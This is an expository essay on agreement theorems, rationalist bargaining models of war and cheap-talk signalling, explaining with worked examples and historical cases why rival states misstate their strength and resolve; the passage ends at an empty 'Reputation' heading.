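# Incentives to misrepresent strength and the credibility of exchanged conflict forecasts

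## Agreement theorems, bargaining and the assumption of honest reports

A conflict forecast is an estimate of how a fight between two parties would end. Governments form such estimates before wars, and litigants form them before trials. When the two forecasts clash, each party may hold out for terms that the other refuses, and they can end up fighting even though some settlement would have left both better off. Comparing forecasts could help if both parties report them honestly. According to a group of results in economics known as agreement theorems, rational parties who start from the same assumptions and truthfully tell each other their estimates should end up with the same estimate. But a party to a dispute can often get better terms by seeming stronger than it is.

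A side's *win probability* is an agent's estimate of the chance that the side would win a fight. *Strength* is anything that raises that chance, such as forces, technology or plans. *Resolve* is willingness to fight, which theorists model as a low cost of fighting relative to the value of the prize. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and game theorists call this private information the side's *type*.

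### Aumann's theorem

A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to the possible states of the world before seeing any evidence. A *posterior* is the agent's estimate after updating on its evidence with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. Two agents with the same prior can hold different posteriors if they have seen different evidence.

A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, explains this with a puzzle about children who have mud on their foreheads. With two muddy children, each sees the other's mud, so each knows that at least one forehead is muddy. This is not yet common knowledge, because each child's own forehead might be clean, so neither knows that the other sees mud. It becomes common knowledge when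 a teacher announces that at least one forehead is muddy. She then asks whether either child can tell that its own forehead is muddy, and neither can. A child who saw a clean forehead would have known that its own was muddy, so each now infers that the other sees mud. When the teacher asks again, both children know that their own foreheads are muddy.

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two agents have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. In his phrase, they cannot agree to disagree. In the proof, each agent's evidence divides the possible states of the world into groups, and the agent knows only which group contains the true state. The two agents have common knowledge only that the true state lies in some larger set, which is made up of whole groups of the first agent's and also of whole groups of the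 second's. If the first agent's posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same in each of that agent's groups within the larger set, so it equals the probability of the event given the whole set. The same holds for the second agent, so the two posteriors are equal.

The result holds approximately even without perfect common knowledge. *Common $p$-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) recounts that later theorists replaced knowledge with a sufficiently strong degree of belief and found that if agents nearly have common knowledge of their posteriors, those posteriors must be close.

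### Announcing estimates in turn

Aumann's theorem does not show how posteriors become common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, described a procedure by which they can. The first agent announces its posterior. The second works out what evidence could have led the first to that number, discards the states of the world that do not fit, revises its own posterior and announces the result. The first agent does the same with this reply, and the exchange continues. Each informative announcement rules out some states, which can happen only a finite number of times if the number of states is finite. The two agents then have the same posterior, and it is common knowledge, although neither has told the other what evidence it saw.

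The agents draw inferences from each other's estimates, which has little in common with haggling towards the middle. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong gives an example in which the agents agree at the outset and still change their estimates. A coin is biased 90 percent towards heads or 90 percent towards tails, with equal chances, and somebody flips it twice. Each agent sees one flip, perhaps the same one, and both see heads, so each puts the chance of a heads bias at 90 percent. Once one says so, the other learns that its partner also saw heads, allows for the possibility that they saw the same flip, and raises its estimate to about 94 percent.

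Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two agents following this procedure may repeat the same conflicting estimates for any given number of rounds before they suddenly agree. Four decades later, in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved that almost any finite sequence of announced probabilities could open a rational conversation. The only exception is a sequence in which one agent announces complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. Estimates that jump about or stay fixed are therefore poor evidence that either party was reasoning badly.

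Agreement also does not guarantee that the agents have used everything they know. In another of the review's examples, two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that the rolls match. Both say one in six whatever they rolled, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although sharing their rolls would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found such cases to be rare. If the dice are slightly and unevenly loaded, for instance, each roll leads to a different estimate, which reveals the roll. However, *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) constructs games in which agents who talk until they agree on the best action earn far less than they would with perfect play.

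### How long it takes, and the word "honest"

Agreement need not take impossibly long even when each party knows a great deal. Aaronson set out to prove the opposite, but *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two agents with a common prior can come within ε of each other, with high probability, on a quantity between 0 and 1 by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. In the more exact version, agents who take turns announcing their estimates come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. Agreement to within ten percentage points with 90 percent probability thus takes no more than 1,000 messages. The proof uses the average of the squared estimates. While the agents still disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, every message raises this average by more than δε². The average cannot exceed 1, because the estimates never do, so the number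 of such messages is limited to 1/(δε²).

The bound does not depend on how much either side knows. Two general staffs could in principle agree on the odds of a war without showing each other their files, which is much of the appeal of exchanging forecasts.

Agreement does not require perfect rationality either. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) recovered Aaronson's bound under a weaker condition for a human and a predictive model that discuss a long series of cases. Each party's predictions must be right on average across all the cases in which it gave a particular number in reply to a particular number from the other, so a party that habitually inflated its numbers would fail. Their motivating example is a doctor and a diagnostic model that share the goal of finding the right answer for the patient.

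Aaronson's abstract describes Aumann's theorem as a result about "honest, rational Bayesian agents", and Cowen and Hanson, in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, likewise write of "honest truth-seeking agents". Aumann's own statement does not mention honesty and does not need to, because it assumes that the posteriors are already common knowledge. Honesty becomes necessary when the posteriors have to become common knowledge through announcements. If an agent may announce a number it does not believe, the listener can no longer infer the evidence from the number. Even two truthful agents need more than their own honesty. Answering a reader of his 2015 talk, Aaronson agreed that these results assume common knowledge of honesty and rationality, so that neither agent doubts the other, or doubts that the other trusts it.

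Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that Aumann's proof also relies on easily missed assumptions: it must be common knowledge between the agents which prior they share and that both update on it in the standard way. Two hostile governments would find these conditions hard to meet, but a conflict of interest most directly undermines the assumption of honesty. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), which applies the agreement framework to AI systems and their users, builds in a reason for the human to collaborate and acknowledges that the process may never converge with non-cooperative agents.

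### Bargaining under the threat of a fight

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) provides the standard model of rivals who can either settle or fight. Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes it all. A expects to win with probability p, B expects to win with probability r, and fighting would cost them cA and cB, in the same units as the prize. If both sides are risk-neutral, a fight is worth p − cA to A and r − cB to B.

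Now take a settlement that gives A the share x and B the remaining 1 − x. A prefers it to fighting if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than r − cB, or in other words if x is less than 1 − r + cB. The shares that satisfy both conditions make up the *bargaining range*. A settlement that both sides can accept exists only if

p + r ≤ 1 + cA + cB.

At exact equality a single division survives, and it leaves both sides indifferent between settling and fighting.

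If the two sides share one estimate of the odds, then r is 1 − p and the range runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is the combined cost of the fight, which the two sides save by settling. In Fearon's illustration, the prize is $100 and fighting costs each side $20. When both put their chances at 50 percent, a fight is worth $30 to each, so they have plenty of room to settle. When both are sure of winning, each demands at least $80, and no split of the $100 satisfies both.

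| Each side's estimate of its own chance | p + r | Least that each side accepts | What A can receive in a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | $30 | $30 to $70 |
| 60% | 1.2 | $40 | $40 to $60 |
| 70% | 1.4 | $50 | $50 only |
| 100% | 2.0 | $80 | nothing that B would accept |

Moderate overconfidence therefore still leaves room for a settlement if war would bring heavy losses, but the smaller those losses, the less disagreement it takes to eliminate that room. Real disagreements can be large. According to Fearon, on the eve of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimated chances of winning added up to nearly 1.5.

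### What an honest exchange would repair

Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs. Two fully rational sides can therefore both be optimistic about a war only if they have private information, though wishful thinking or the complexity of war may explain many actual disagreements. Each side should see that its own estimate is suspect, since it leaves out what the other side knows. Both could gain by sharing information, arriving at a common estimate and finding the settlements that their disagreement had hidden. Fearon cites Aumann at this point in the argument.

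A small example shows how honest reports can make a settlement possible again. The prize is still $100 and a fight still costs each side $20, but each side is now either strong or weak, with equal chances and independently of the other. A strong side always beats a weak one, and sides of equal strength have even odds. Suppose both are strong. Neither knows the other's type, so each puts its own chance of winning at 75 percent and values a fight at $55. No division of $100 gives both sides that much. Now A truthfully announces 75 percent. A weak A would have said 25 percent, so B concludes that A is strong and lowers its own estimate to 50 percent. B announces this new estimate. A weak B, knowing that A is strong, would have announced zero, so A concludes that B is strong too. The sum p + r has fallen from 1.5 to 1, and both sides can again accept any division that gives A between $30 and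 $70.

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) use related logic to argue that mutual optimism cannot cause a war that requires both sides to choose to fight, because a side that sees its opponent equally ready to fight should infer that it has overrated itself or underrated the opponent. Their result does not apply to wars that one side can start alone.

Even if A and B honestly exchanged win probabilities and agreed about the odds, A might still not know how much B minds the cost of fighting, and that uncertainty can cause war. In Fearon's model, A seizes part of the prize, and B either accepts the loss or goes to war. A would take exactly as much as B would tolerate if it knew B's costs, but when it does not know them and its own costs are not too large, its best choice generally carries some risk of war. Removing that risk would require honest reports about resolve as well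 as strength.

The same example also shows why we can't assume that rivals will report honestly. Suppose that B is strong as before but A is weak. If A truthfully announces 25 percent, B knows that it would win and insists on at least $80, leaving A at most $20. If A announces 75 percent and B believes it, B thinks the odds are even and would settle for as little as $30, so A might get as much as $70. The false report would also improve A's prospects against a weak B. Honest reports that the listener believes are therefore not an *equilibrium* here, meaning a set of strategies in which no side gains by changing its own strategy alone.

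## Why rivals misstate their strength and resolve

A weak side that passes for strong gets better terms, and its rival knows this. The incentive to misrepresent strength is central to Fearon's explanation of war, because private information alone does not explain why rational governments fight. In 1914, German leaders did not know whether Britain and Russia would fight if Austria attacked Serbia. They could have asked, and they might have avoided a ruinous war if they could have trusted the answers. An explanation of war based on missing information must therefore also show what stops governments from sharing it.

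Fearon argues that a government in such a conversation has a reason to be candid, because it wants to avoid the costs of a fight. But it also wants a favourable settlement, and candour often makes that harder to get. It may win concessions or deter later challenges by exaggerating its strength or resolve. If conceding in one dispute would show other rivals that it finds war costly, it may overstate its stake in that dispute, or even fight over it, to protect its reputation. At other times a government is better off hiding its strength or its willingness to fight, because candour would expose it to attack, spoil a surprise or make it look like the aggressor.

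### The announcement game

To test whether talking could help, Fearon added an announcement to his model in which A seizes part of the prize without knowing how bad B would find a war. Before A moves, B can say whatever it likes about which interests it would fight for. B gives up nothing by making this statement, which binds neither side and which A cannot check. Game theorists call such a message *cheap talk*.

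If A demanded less after some statements than after others, every type of B, however willing to fight, would make whichever statement led to the smallest demand. A would learn nothing from it and have no reason to demand less. Fearon proved that in equilibrium A makes the same demand whatever B says, and that the overall risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

If two statements led to different demands, any type of B that would give in to the larger demand could do better by making the other statement. Only types that would rather fight would still make the statement that brings the larger demand, so that demand would certainly cause a war. But A would never make such a demand, since it can always ask for little enough that every type gives in, and it prefers that to fighting. All statements must therefore lead to the same demand. If that demand is A's best choice after every statement,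 it is also A's best choice on average, so A would have made it without any talk.

The result depends on Fearon's assumption that A does not choose at random among several demands. He conjectured that A never would and found no counterexample, but he could not prove it. His proof also covers only private information about B's costs, although he draws the same conclusion about strength. Under the result, B's words may still shift A's beliefs, but not enough to change what A demands. Fearon adds that announcements can matter if they are costly, if the same rivals meet often enough to build reputations, and in some other kinds of bargaining.

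### A worked example

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and a fight would cost each side 0.1. B is either weak, with a 0.3 probability of winning a fight, or strong, with a 0.7 probability. B knows which, but A considers the two equally likely. A can offer B a share of 0.3 or 0.7. If B accepts, A keeps the rest, and if B refuses, they fight. Each offer equals one type's probability of winning, so settling on those terms leaves A and that type each 0.1 better off than fighting.

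| | Weak B | Strong B |
|---|---|---|
| B's chance of winning a fight | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| What a fight is worth to B | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| What B gets if A offers 0.3 | 0.3 (accepts) | 0.6 (fights) |
| What B gets if A offers 0.7 | 0.7 (accepts) | 0.7 (accepts) |
| What A gets if it offers 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| What A gets if it offers 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The generous offer gives A 0.3 for certain. The low offer gives A 0.7 if B is weak and 0.2 if B is strong, or 0.45 on average. A therefore makes the low offer of 0.3, and B fights if it is strong.

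Both sides would gain if A knew B's type. A would offer 0.3 to weak B and 0.7 to strong B, nobody would fight, and each side would get 0.5 on average. Without that knowledge, each side gets only 0.45 on average. War reduces their combined payoff by 0.2 and breaks out half the time, so together they lose 0.1 on average.

Strong B would like to report its true win probability of 0.7. If A believed the report, it would raise its offer, and strong B would get 0.7 instead of the 0.6 that a fight is worth. But weak B would make the same report, because it would get 0.7 instead of 0.3 if A believed it, a gain four times as large as strong B's. Since both types report 0.7, A still considers them equally likely and still offers 0.3.

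Fearon's assumption that A does not randomize is unnecessary here. Both types of B do better the more likely A is to make the generous offer, so both would send whichever message made that offer most likely. The generous offer is worthwhile for A only if B is at least 80 percent likely to be strong, and a message that both types send cannot convince A of that, so it would not influence A.

The result also does not depend on limiting A to two offers. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar analyse a similar model in which the uninformed side may offer any share. Its choice is between the least the weak type would accept and the least the strong type would accept, which are 0.2 and 0.6 with the numbers used here. They show that it makes the lower offer, which the strong type would reject, unless the chance of facing the strong type exceeds a threshold.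 The threshold is the gap between the two types' win probabilities divided by the sum of that gap and the combined costs of fighting. Here that is 0.4 divided by 0.6, or two thirds, so at even odds A still makes the low offer.

Even a true report of strength can be disbelieved, as happened in the American Civil War. In September 1862 a Confederate force demanded the surrender of a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, and attacked when the garrison refused. The defenders drove it off. A much larger Confederate army of about 24,000 then arrived, and its commander truthfully told the garrison that an overwhelming force surrounded it. The Union commander, John Wilder, replied that he had heard similar assurances before. He surrendered only after the Confederates let him ride along their lines and count their guns, as Lindsey (2015) recounts in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and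 War*.

### Why the agreement theorem does not help

After strong B and A have talked in the worked example, A still puts B's chance of winning at 0.5, while B knows it is 0.7. They started from the same prior, and both are rational. This does not contradict Aumann's theorem, which applies only when both posteriors are common knowledge. B can work out that A's posterior is 0.5, but A cannot work out B's, because B would have announced 0.7 even if its chance were 0.3. B's posterior therefore stays private, and the exchange of estimates that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis described never begins.

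Despite this disagreement, a settlement is still possible. A gives itself a 0.5 chance of winning and strong B gives itself 0.7. These add up to 1.2, the most that the bargaining condition allows when each side's cost is 0.1, so both sides would accept only one division, 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, rather than fight. But A will not offer 0.6, because weak B would take it too.

A learns that B is strong only when B refuses 0.3, which a weak B would have accepted. A's estimate then rises to 0.7 and the two sides agree, but the refusal has already started the war. Fey and Ramsay object that in models of this kind, A would now rather make a better offer, and only the arbitrary rules of the game prevent it.

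Slantchev and Tarar give two replies. One is that a refusal may not change A's mind when B can be of more than two types. In their example, B's chance of winning is 25, 50 or 75 percent, and each side's cost is again 0.1. If the middle type has a probability of one third and the strongest a probability below 0.4, A opens with an offer that only the weakest type accepts. After a refusal, A would still risk an offer that the strongest type rejects.

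Their other reply concerns the case where A can always reopen talks after a refusal. In the worked example, if A were sure to raise its offer to 0.7 after B refused 0.3, weak B would refuse too, to get the better offer. A learns something from a refusal only because refusing may lead to war. Slantchev and Tarar analysed a version in which B cannot start a war unless A lets the refusal stand, and found that A never concedes anything. Their reply is persuasive for disputes where either side can attack when it chooses.

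### Disbelieved warnings in July 1914

Fearon illustrates the argument about resolve with the crisis that led to the First World War. After German leaders secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia, they received several indications that Russia would fight. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threatening language or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect. On 18 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders expected Russia to talk tough whether or not it meant to fight, as B does in the announcement game.

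They treated signs of British resolve in much the same way. On 26 July the ambassador in London began to report that Britain might join France and Russia in a war. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg told his assistant that Britain and France might think German mobilization was a bluff and promise to support Russia as a bluff of their own.

Bethmann Hollweg also hid how firmly Germany backed Austria, because revealing it would have made Germany look like the aggressor. That could have cost him the support of the Social Democrats at home and turned British opinion further against Germany. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference. Fearon suggests that this may be why the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, did not see the need for a stronger warning until about 29 July. By then Austria and Germany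 would have found it much harder to back down. Exaggeration and concealment thus both did harm in this crisis, since Germany discounted Russia's warnings as bluster and its own show of moderation may have delayed a stronger warning from Britain.

States have other reasons to understate their resolve. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager points out that a threat can endanger the state that makes it by changing how other states see its intentions. In some equilibria of his model, war occurs because resolved states choose not to communicate their resolve.

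### Reasons to hide strength

Fearon's example of a disagreement about strength is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. In 1903 Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria. Russia refused them, largely because its leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their own largely untested army. Most historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have settled if Russia had been willing to compromise, so Japan had good reason to correct Russia's estimate.

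Japan could not easily convince Russia of its military strength. Russia would have had no reason to believe announcements about the quality of Japanese troops. Japan could have convinced Russia by explaining how it planned to win, but it needed to keep the plan secret because Russia could have prepared for it, making it less likely to work.

Fearon was cautious about how much such secrets explain. If rational leaders often misjudged a rival's strength because they lacked its private information, they should sometimes take its refusal to back down as a sign that it is stronger than they thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often revise their views of a rival's resolve. Disagreements about strength may therefore come more from the difficulty of predicting how a war will go than from secrets. He also acknowledged that nobody had yet worked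 out the theory of why states conceal their strength.

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) models two rivals, A and B, bargaining over a prize. Only B knows whether it is strong or weak, and it demands a share. If A refuses, A can mobilize extra forces before the war begins, which is worthwhile against a strong B but not a weak one. During bargaining, a strong B wants A to think it is strong, so that A will concede more. If bargaining fails, it wants A to think it is weak, so that A will not mobilize. B cannot create both impressions, because A infers B's strength from its demand and then uses that inference to decide whether to mobilize.

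In what Slantchev calls feint equilibria, strong B sometimes makes a large demand and sometimes copies the modest demand of weak B. The large demand is credible because it carries a high risk of war against a prepared opponent, which weak B would not accept. Suppose, for instance, that strong B beats an unprepared A 80 percent of the time and a prepared A 60 percent of the time, and that the figures for weak B are 30 and 25 percent. War costs each side 0.05, extra forces cost A 0.08, and A at first considers the two types equally likely. One equilibrium then looks like this:

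| B's demand | Who makes it | How often A refuses | How A fights after refusing | Average result for strong B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | strong B, three times in four | 8 times in 9 | with extra forces | 0.57 |
| 0.45 | strong B, one time in four; weak B always | 2 times in 5 | without extra forces | 0.57 |

When A hears the modest demand, it puts the chance that B is strong at 20 percent, so extra forces would bring it no net benefit. Strong B hopes that A will refuse, because a settlement is worth 0.45 to it, while war is worth 0.55 if A is prepared and 0.75 if A is not. Slantchev also found that feints become rarer as surprise becomes more valuable. When A has more to lose by being unprepared, it arms on weaker suspicion, so B is less likely to catch it off guard.

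Slantchev's main historical case is China's entry into the Korean War. In late September 1950, the US government was deciding whether to send the US-led United Nations army into North Korea, and it looked for signs that China would intervene. It saw propaganda, inconsistent messages through a diplomatic channel it distrusted, and a few token units of "volunteers", but none of the open preparations it expected from a country serious about fighting. By late November, UN commanders believed their force of more than 440,000 faced at most about 70,000 Chinese troops. On 24 November, General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas.

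China had in fact moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea. They marched over mountain roads, hid every man, animal and piece of equipment during the day, and had orders to stand still if an aircraft appeared. Their counterattack shattered the offensive. A visible build-up might have deterred the Americans, but it would have exposed the troops to superior air power before they could fight. Slantchev admits that his account leaves out domestic politics and that war may have been unavoidable by November. Some historians think that China wanted to fight, in which case its secrecy needs no special explanation. The case shows that states can have a strong motive to hide their strength, but not that this motive prevented a settlement.

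The same reasoning can explain why states keep some defensive alliances secret, even though an ally cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. Slantchev explains that announcing the alliance would prompt the rival to arm or find its own allies. A state may therefore prefer to look weak while bargaining and keep the ally in reserve in case of war.

Weak sides can also have military secrets to protect. In 1943, Sicily was the Allies' only good target in the Mediterranean, and they expected the Germans to realize this. They still staged an elaborate deception to suggest that a large army was about to attack Greece, and Germany moved some forces away from Sicily. Lindsey uses the case to show that overestimating an enemy can be as dangerous as underestimating it, because a defender who guards against attacks the enemy cannot make has fewer troops to stop the ones it can. In his model,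 both weak and strong sides may prefer to fight an opponent who is guessing, even if they could prove the truth at no expense, because the proof would show the opponent how to respond. In Slantchev's model, by contrast, being able to prove strength at no expense would remove the risk of war.

States may create the uncertainty themselves. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, begin with two states that have no private information and must each decide how much to invest in their military before bargaining. They show that, across a large class of models, both states have reason to keep each other uncertain about the exact size of their forces, even though this creates a risk of war. This would help explain why governments spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about the military balance. It also means that exchanging forecasts may not permanently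 remove uncertainty, since the two sides may have reason to create more.

### Lies in both directions

A listener can correct for a bias it knows about. If B always overstated its win probability by 0.2, A could subtract 0.2 and recover the true figure. A cannot do this in the worked example, because weak B exaggerates by 0.4, strong B does not exaggerate, and both report 0.7.

If rivals were only tempted to exaggerate their strength, A could believe any side that called itself weak, because a strong side would never do so. A could also infer that a side was weak if it had an easy and convincing way to show strength and did not use it. American officials reasoned much like this in 1950. But if strong sides also have reasons to look weak, A can no longer assume that a side reporting weakness is weak.

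Suppose that A faces a hundred weak rivals and a hundred strong ones. Three quarters of the weak rivals claim to be strong, and a quarter of the strong ones claim to be weak. A then hears 150 claims of strength, of which 75 are true, and 50 claims of weakness, of which 25 are true. Whichever claim A hears, the chance that the rival is strong is still 50 percent. If A knew that weak rivals bluff but not that strong ones feign weakness, it would believe every claim of weakness and be wrong half the time.

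To interpret either claim correctly, A has to know how often weak rivals bluff and how often strong ones feign weakness. Those rates depend on whether a rival expects to settle or to fight, and that expectation can change within days during a crisis, so A's past experience with a rival is an unreliable guide to the rival's current report.

Deception also makes it harder for the deceiver to learn from its rival. Suppose B has persuaded A that B is weak, and A then honestly reports that it is very likely to win. Normally B should take such confidence as a sign that A may know something B does not. But Slantchev points out that because B has been trying to make A overconfident, it cannot treat A's confidence as evidence that its own estimate is wrong. B will tend to dismiss A's forecast even if A also has good reasons for it that are unknown to B.

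## What an unverified report can still convey

Cheap talk fails in Fearon's announcement game because every type of B wants A to believe the same thing. A claim that nobody can check may still be informative if what the speaker wants the listener to believe depends on the truth. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, compare two versions of a job interview. A firm has a demanding job that suits an able worker and an easy one that suits a less able worker, and only the applicant knows her ability. In one version, an able applicant would be bored in the easy job and a less able one could not cope with the demanding job. Neither has a reason to lie, so the firm can ask the applicant which she is. In the other version, the demanding job pays so well that the applicant wants it whatever her ability, so she always claims to be able and the firm learns nothing.

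Honest talk may fail even in the first version of the interview. If the firm ignores whatever the applicant says, she may as well speak at random, and then the firm is right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when the two sides share a language and neither has a reason to lie. People usually start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In the second version, though, babbling is the only equilibrium.

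### When interests partly agree

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases in between. A sender knows something the receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender's preferred action differs from the receiver's by an amount called the bias, b. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth.

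Suppose a government asks one of its generals how likely an offensive is to succeed. The general knows the true chance, while the government considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The government wants to commit a share of its reserves equal to the true chance, and the general wants that share to be larger by b. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the share committed and the share it wanted.

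Suppose b is 0.1, so the general wants the government to commit 0.1 more than the actual chance. If the government believed every number, a general who knew that the chance was 0.4 would report 0.5. If the government subtracted 0.1 from each report, the general would report 0.6. But the general can credibly say whether the chance is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it. The government then commits the average chance in that interval, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A general who knows that the chance is 0.2 wants a commitment of 0.3. Saying "high" would overshoot that by 0.35, while saying "low" falls short by only 0.15, so the general says "low".

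The boundary has to be at 0.3 because a general who knows that the chance is exactly 0.3 wants a commitment of 0.4, halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, and so does not mind which word to use. For any bias, the boundary t must satisfy

t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

If b is 0.3, this formula puts the boundary below zero, so two categories are impossible. Even a general who knows the offensive is hopeless wants a commitment of 0.3. If "low" meant hopeless and "high" meant anything better, the government would commit nothing after "low" and about 0.5 after "high", and 0.5 is closer to what the general wants. Every general would therefore say "high", and the government would commit 0.5 whatever it heard.

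Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the general rule for this example, that each interval is 4b wider than the one below it. N categories are possible as long as the bias, b, is small enough that 2bN(N − 1) is below 1.

| Bias b | Most categories possible | Boundaries between them | Government's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.11 |
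| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. Because the general is tempted to overstate the chance, the categories are narrowest at the bottom, and the government can estimate the chance more precisely from a low report than from a high one. Poor communication also hurts the general, whose average loss equals the government's plus b². Both would therefore prefer more categories if the general could use them credibly.

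A longer conversation can convey slightly more. In an example Wolitzky takes from Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, b is again 0.1 and the sender first says whether the truth is above 0.2. If so, a public lottery gives the sender a 5 in 9 chance to say whether it is also above 0.4. A sender who knows the truth is just below 0.2 says so, because claiming more would risk an action far above what the sender wants. The longer exchange reduces the receiver's average squared error only from about 0.031 to 0.030.

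### Why a fixed prize is close to the worst case

The general in this example would exaggerate only so far, because the general does not want the government to commit everything to a doubtful offensive. A rival in a dispute over a fixed prize has no such limit. Every type of rival wants to pass for the strongest, so the bias is largest for the weakest type.

Wolitzky gives two cases in which every equilibrium is uninformative. The first is a zero-sum game, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. The second is a game in which the sender always wants the receiver to choose the same one of two actions. The dispute between A and B is not zero-sum, because war hurts both. But it fits the second case when A can make only a low or a generous offer, because every type of B wants the generous one.

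Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, proved a more general result for a seller and a buyer who bargain over one good. The seller knows its own cost, the buyer knows what the good is worth to it, and they may talk for any fixed number of rounds before the seller names a price. For every equilibrium, there is another with uninformative messages in which every type of buyer and seller has the same expected payoff as in the first. This holds even if the players choose messages or prices at random.

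Fearon's game has the same form when the private information concerns the costs of fighting. A's demand corresponds to the price, peace to the good, and the ends of the bargaining range, p − cA and p + cB, to the seller's cost and the buyer's value. If fighting is worth something to each side, the theorem therefore covers the case Fearon left open, in which A chooses at random among several demands. Talk might change A's demand, but it could not raise the expected payoff of any type of either side.

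### Disputes over several issues

The result depends on there being only one good. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. Only the seller knows their quality, and it wants to sell either one. The buyer would learn nothing from praise for both, but the seller can credibly say which is better because it has no reason to prefer either answer. In his example, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and both parties benefit.

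A government could similarly tell its rival which of two disputed provinces it values more, and they could then trade concessions. Its claim that its navy was stronger than its army might even be believable, if the opposite claim would win it the same terms. The rival would learn something about the relative strength of the government's forces but not about its overall win probability, which the government would still want to exaggerate. The rival would also learn where to prepare. Wolitzky adds that such equilibria may be fragile. They require the sender to be indifferent between messages, so a slight private preference for one could lead it to send that message whether or not it was true.

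### A shared interest in avoiding a fight

According to Fearon's summary, Farrell and Gibbons (1988) found in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* that a party may use talk to signal credibly that it is willing to negotiate seriously, and that this affects the terms that follow. The signal is believable if sending it makes a deal more likely but the terms worse, because only a party that badly wants a deal will accept that trade-off.

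*On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) documents such a trade-off in millions of online bargaining exchanges. Items listed at multiples of $100 attracted offers 8 to 12 percent lower but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. The researchers argue that some sellers use round numbers to show that they will accept a lower price to sell faster. A patient seller has reason not to copy them, since it would get lower offers in return for speed it does not need.

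Reports of strength could work in the same way only if claiming to be strong made war more likely. In the two-type example, weak B gets 0.3 from admitting weakness, 0.7 from a successful bluff and 0.2 from a fight, so it would prefer to admit weakness only if a claim of strength led to war more than 80 percent of the time. But a successful bluff makes war less likely because it brings the generous offer.

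In real negotiations, a government that boasts may drive its rival to walk out before making any offer. A weak government that fears this may say it is ready to talk. Its rival can then infer that the government probably dislikes the prospect of war, but the cause could be weakness, low resolve or both, so the rival cannot infer a win probability from the statement.

### Several audiences

A speaker who wants to exaggerate to one listener may want to do the opposite with another. Wolitzky explains that if both hear the same public statement, these temptations can offset each other and make honesty worthwhile. But a speaker who might be honest in private with a listener who shares its interests may have to be uninformative when a rival is also listening.

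Suppose that B must announce its type publicly and that a foreign patron will pay B a subsidy if it says it is weak. Weak B could gain 0.4 by bluffing, so it will admit weakness only if the subsidy is worth at least 0.4 to it. If strong B called itself weak, it would get a war instead of the generous offer and be 0.1 worse off, so the subsidy must be worth no more than 0.1 to strong B to keep it from lying. A cash payment worth the same to both types cannot meet both conditions, but help that a strong state hardly needs might.

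Many of a government's other audiences would give it more reason to exaggerate. Allies deciding whether to join a war, lenders deciding whether to finance it and soldiers deciding whether to fight all prefer a side that looks likely to win. And if two rivals exchange forecasts in secret, as they might well prefer to, no other audience hears the reports.

### Reputation

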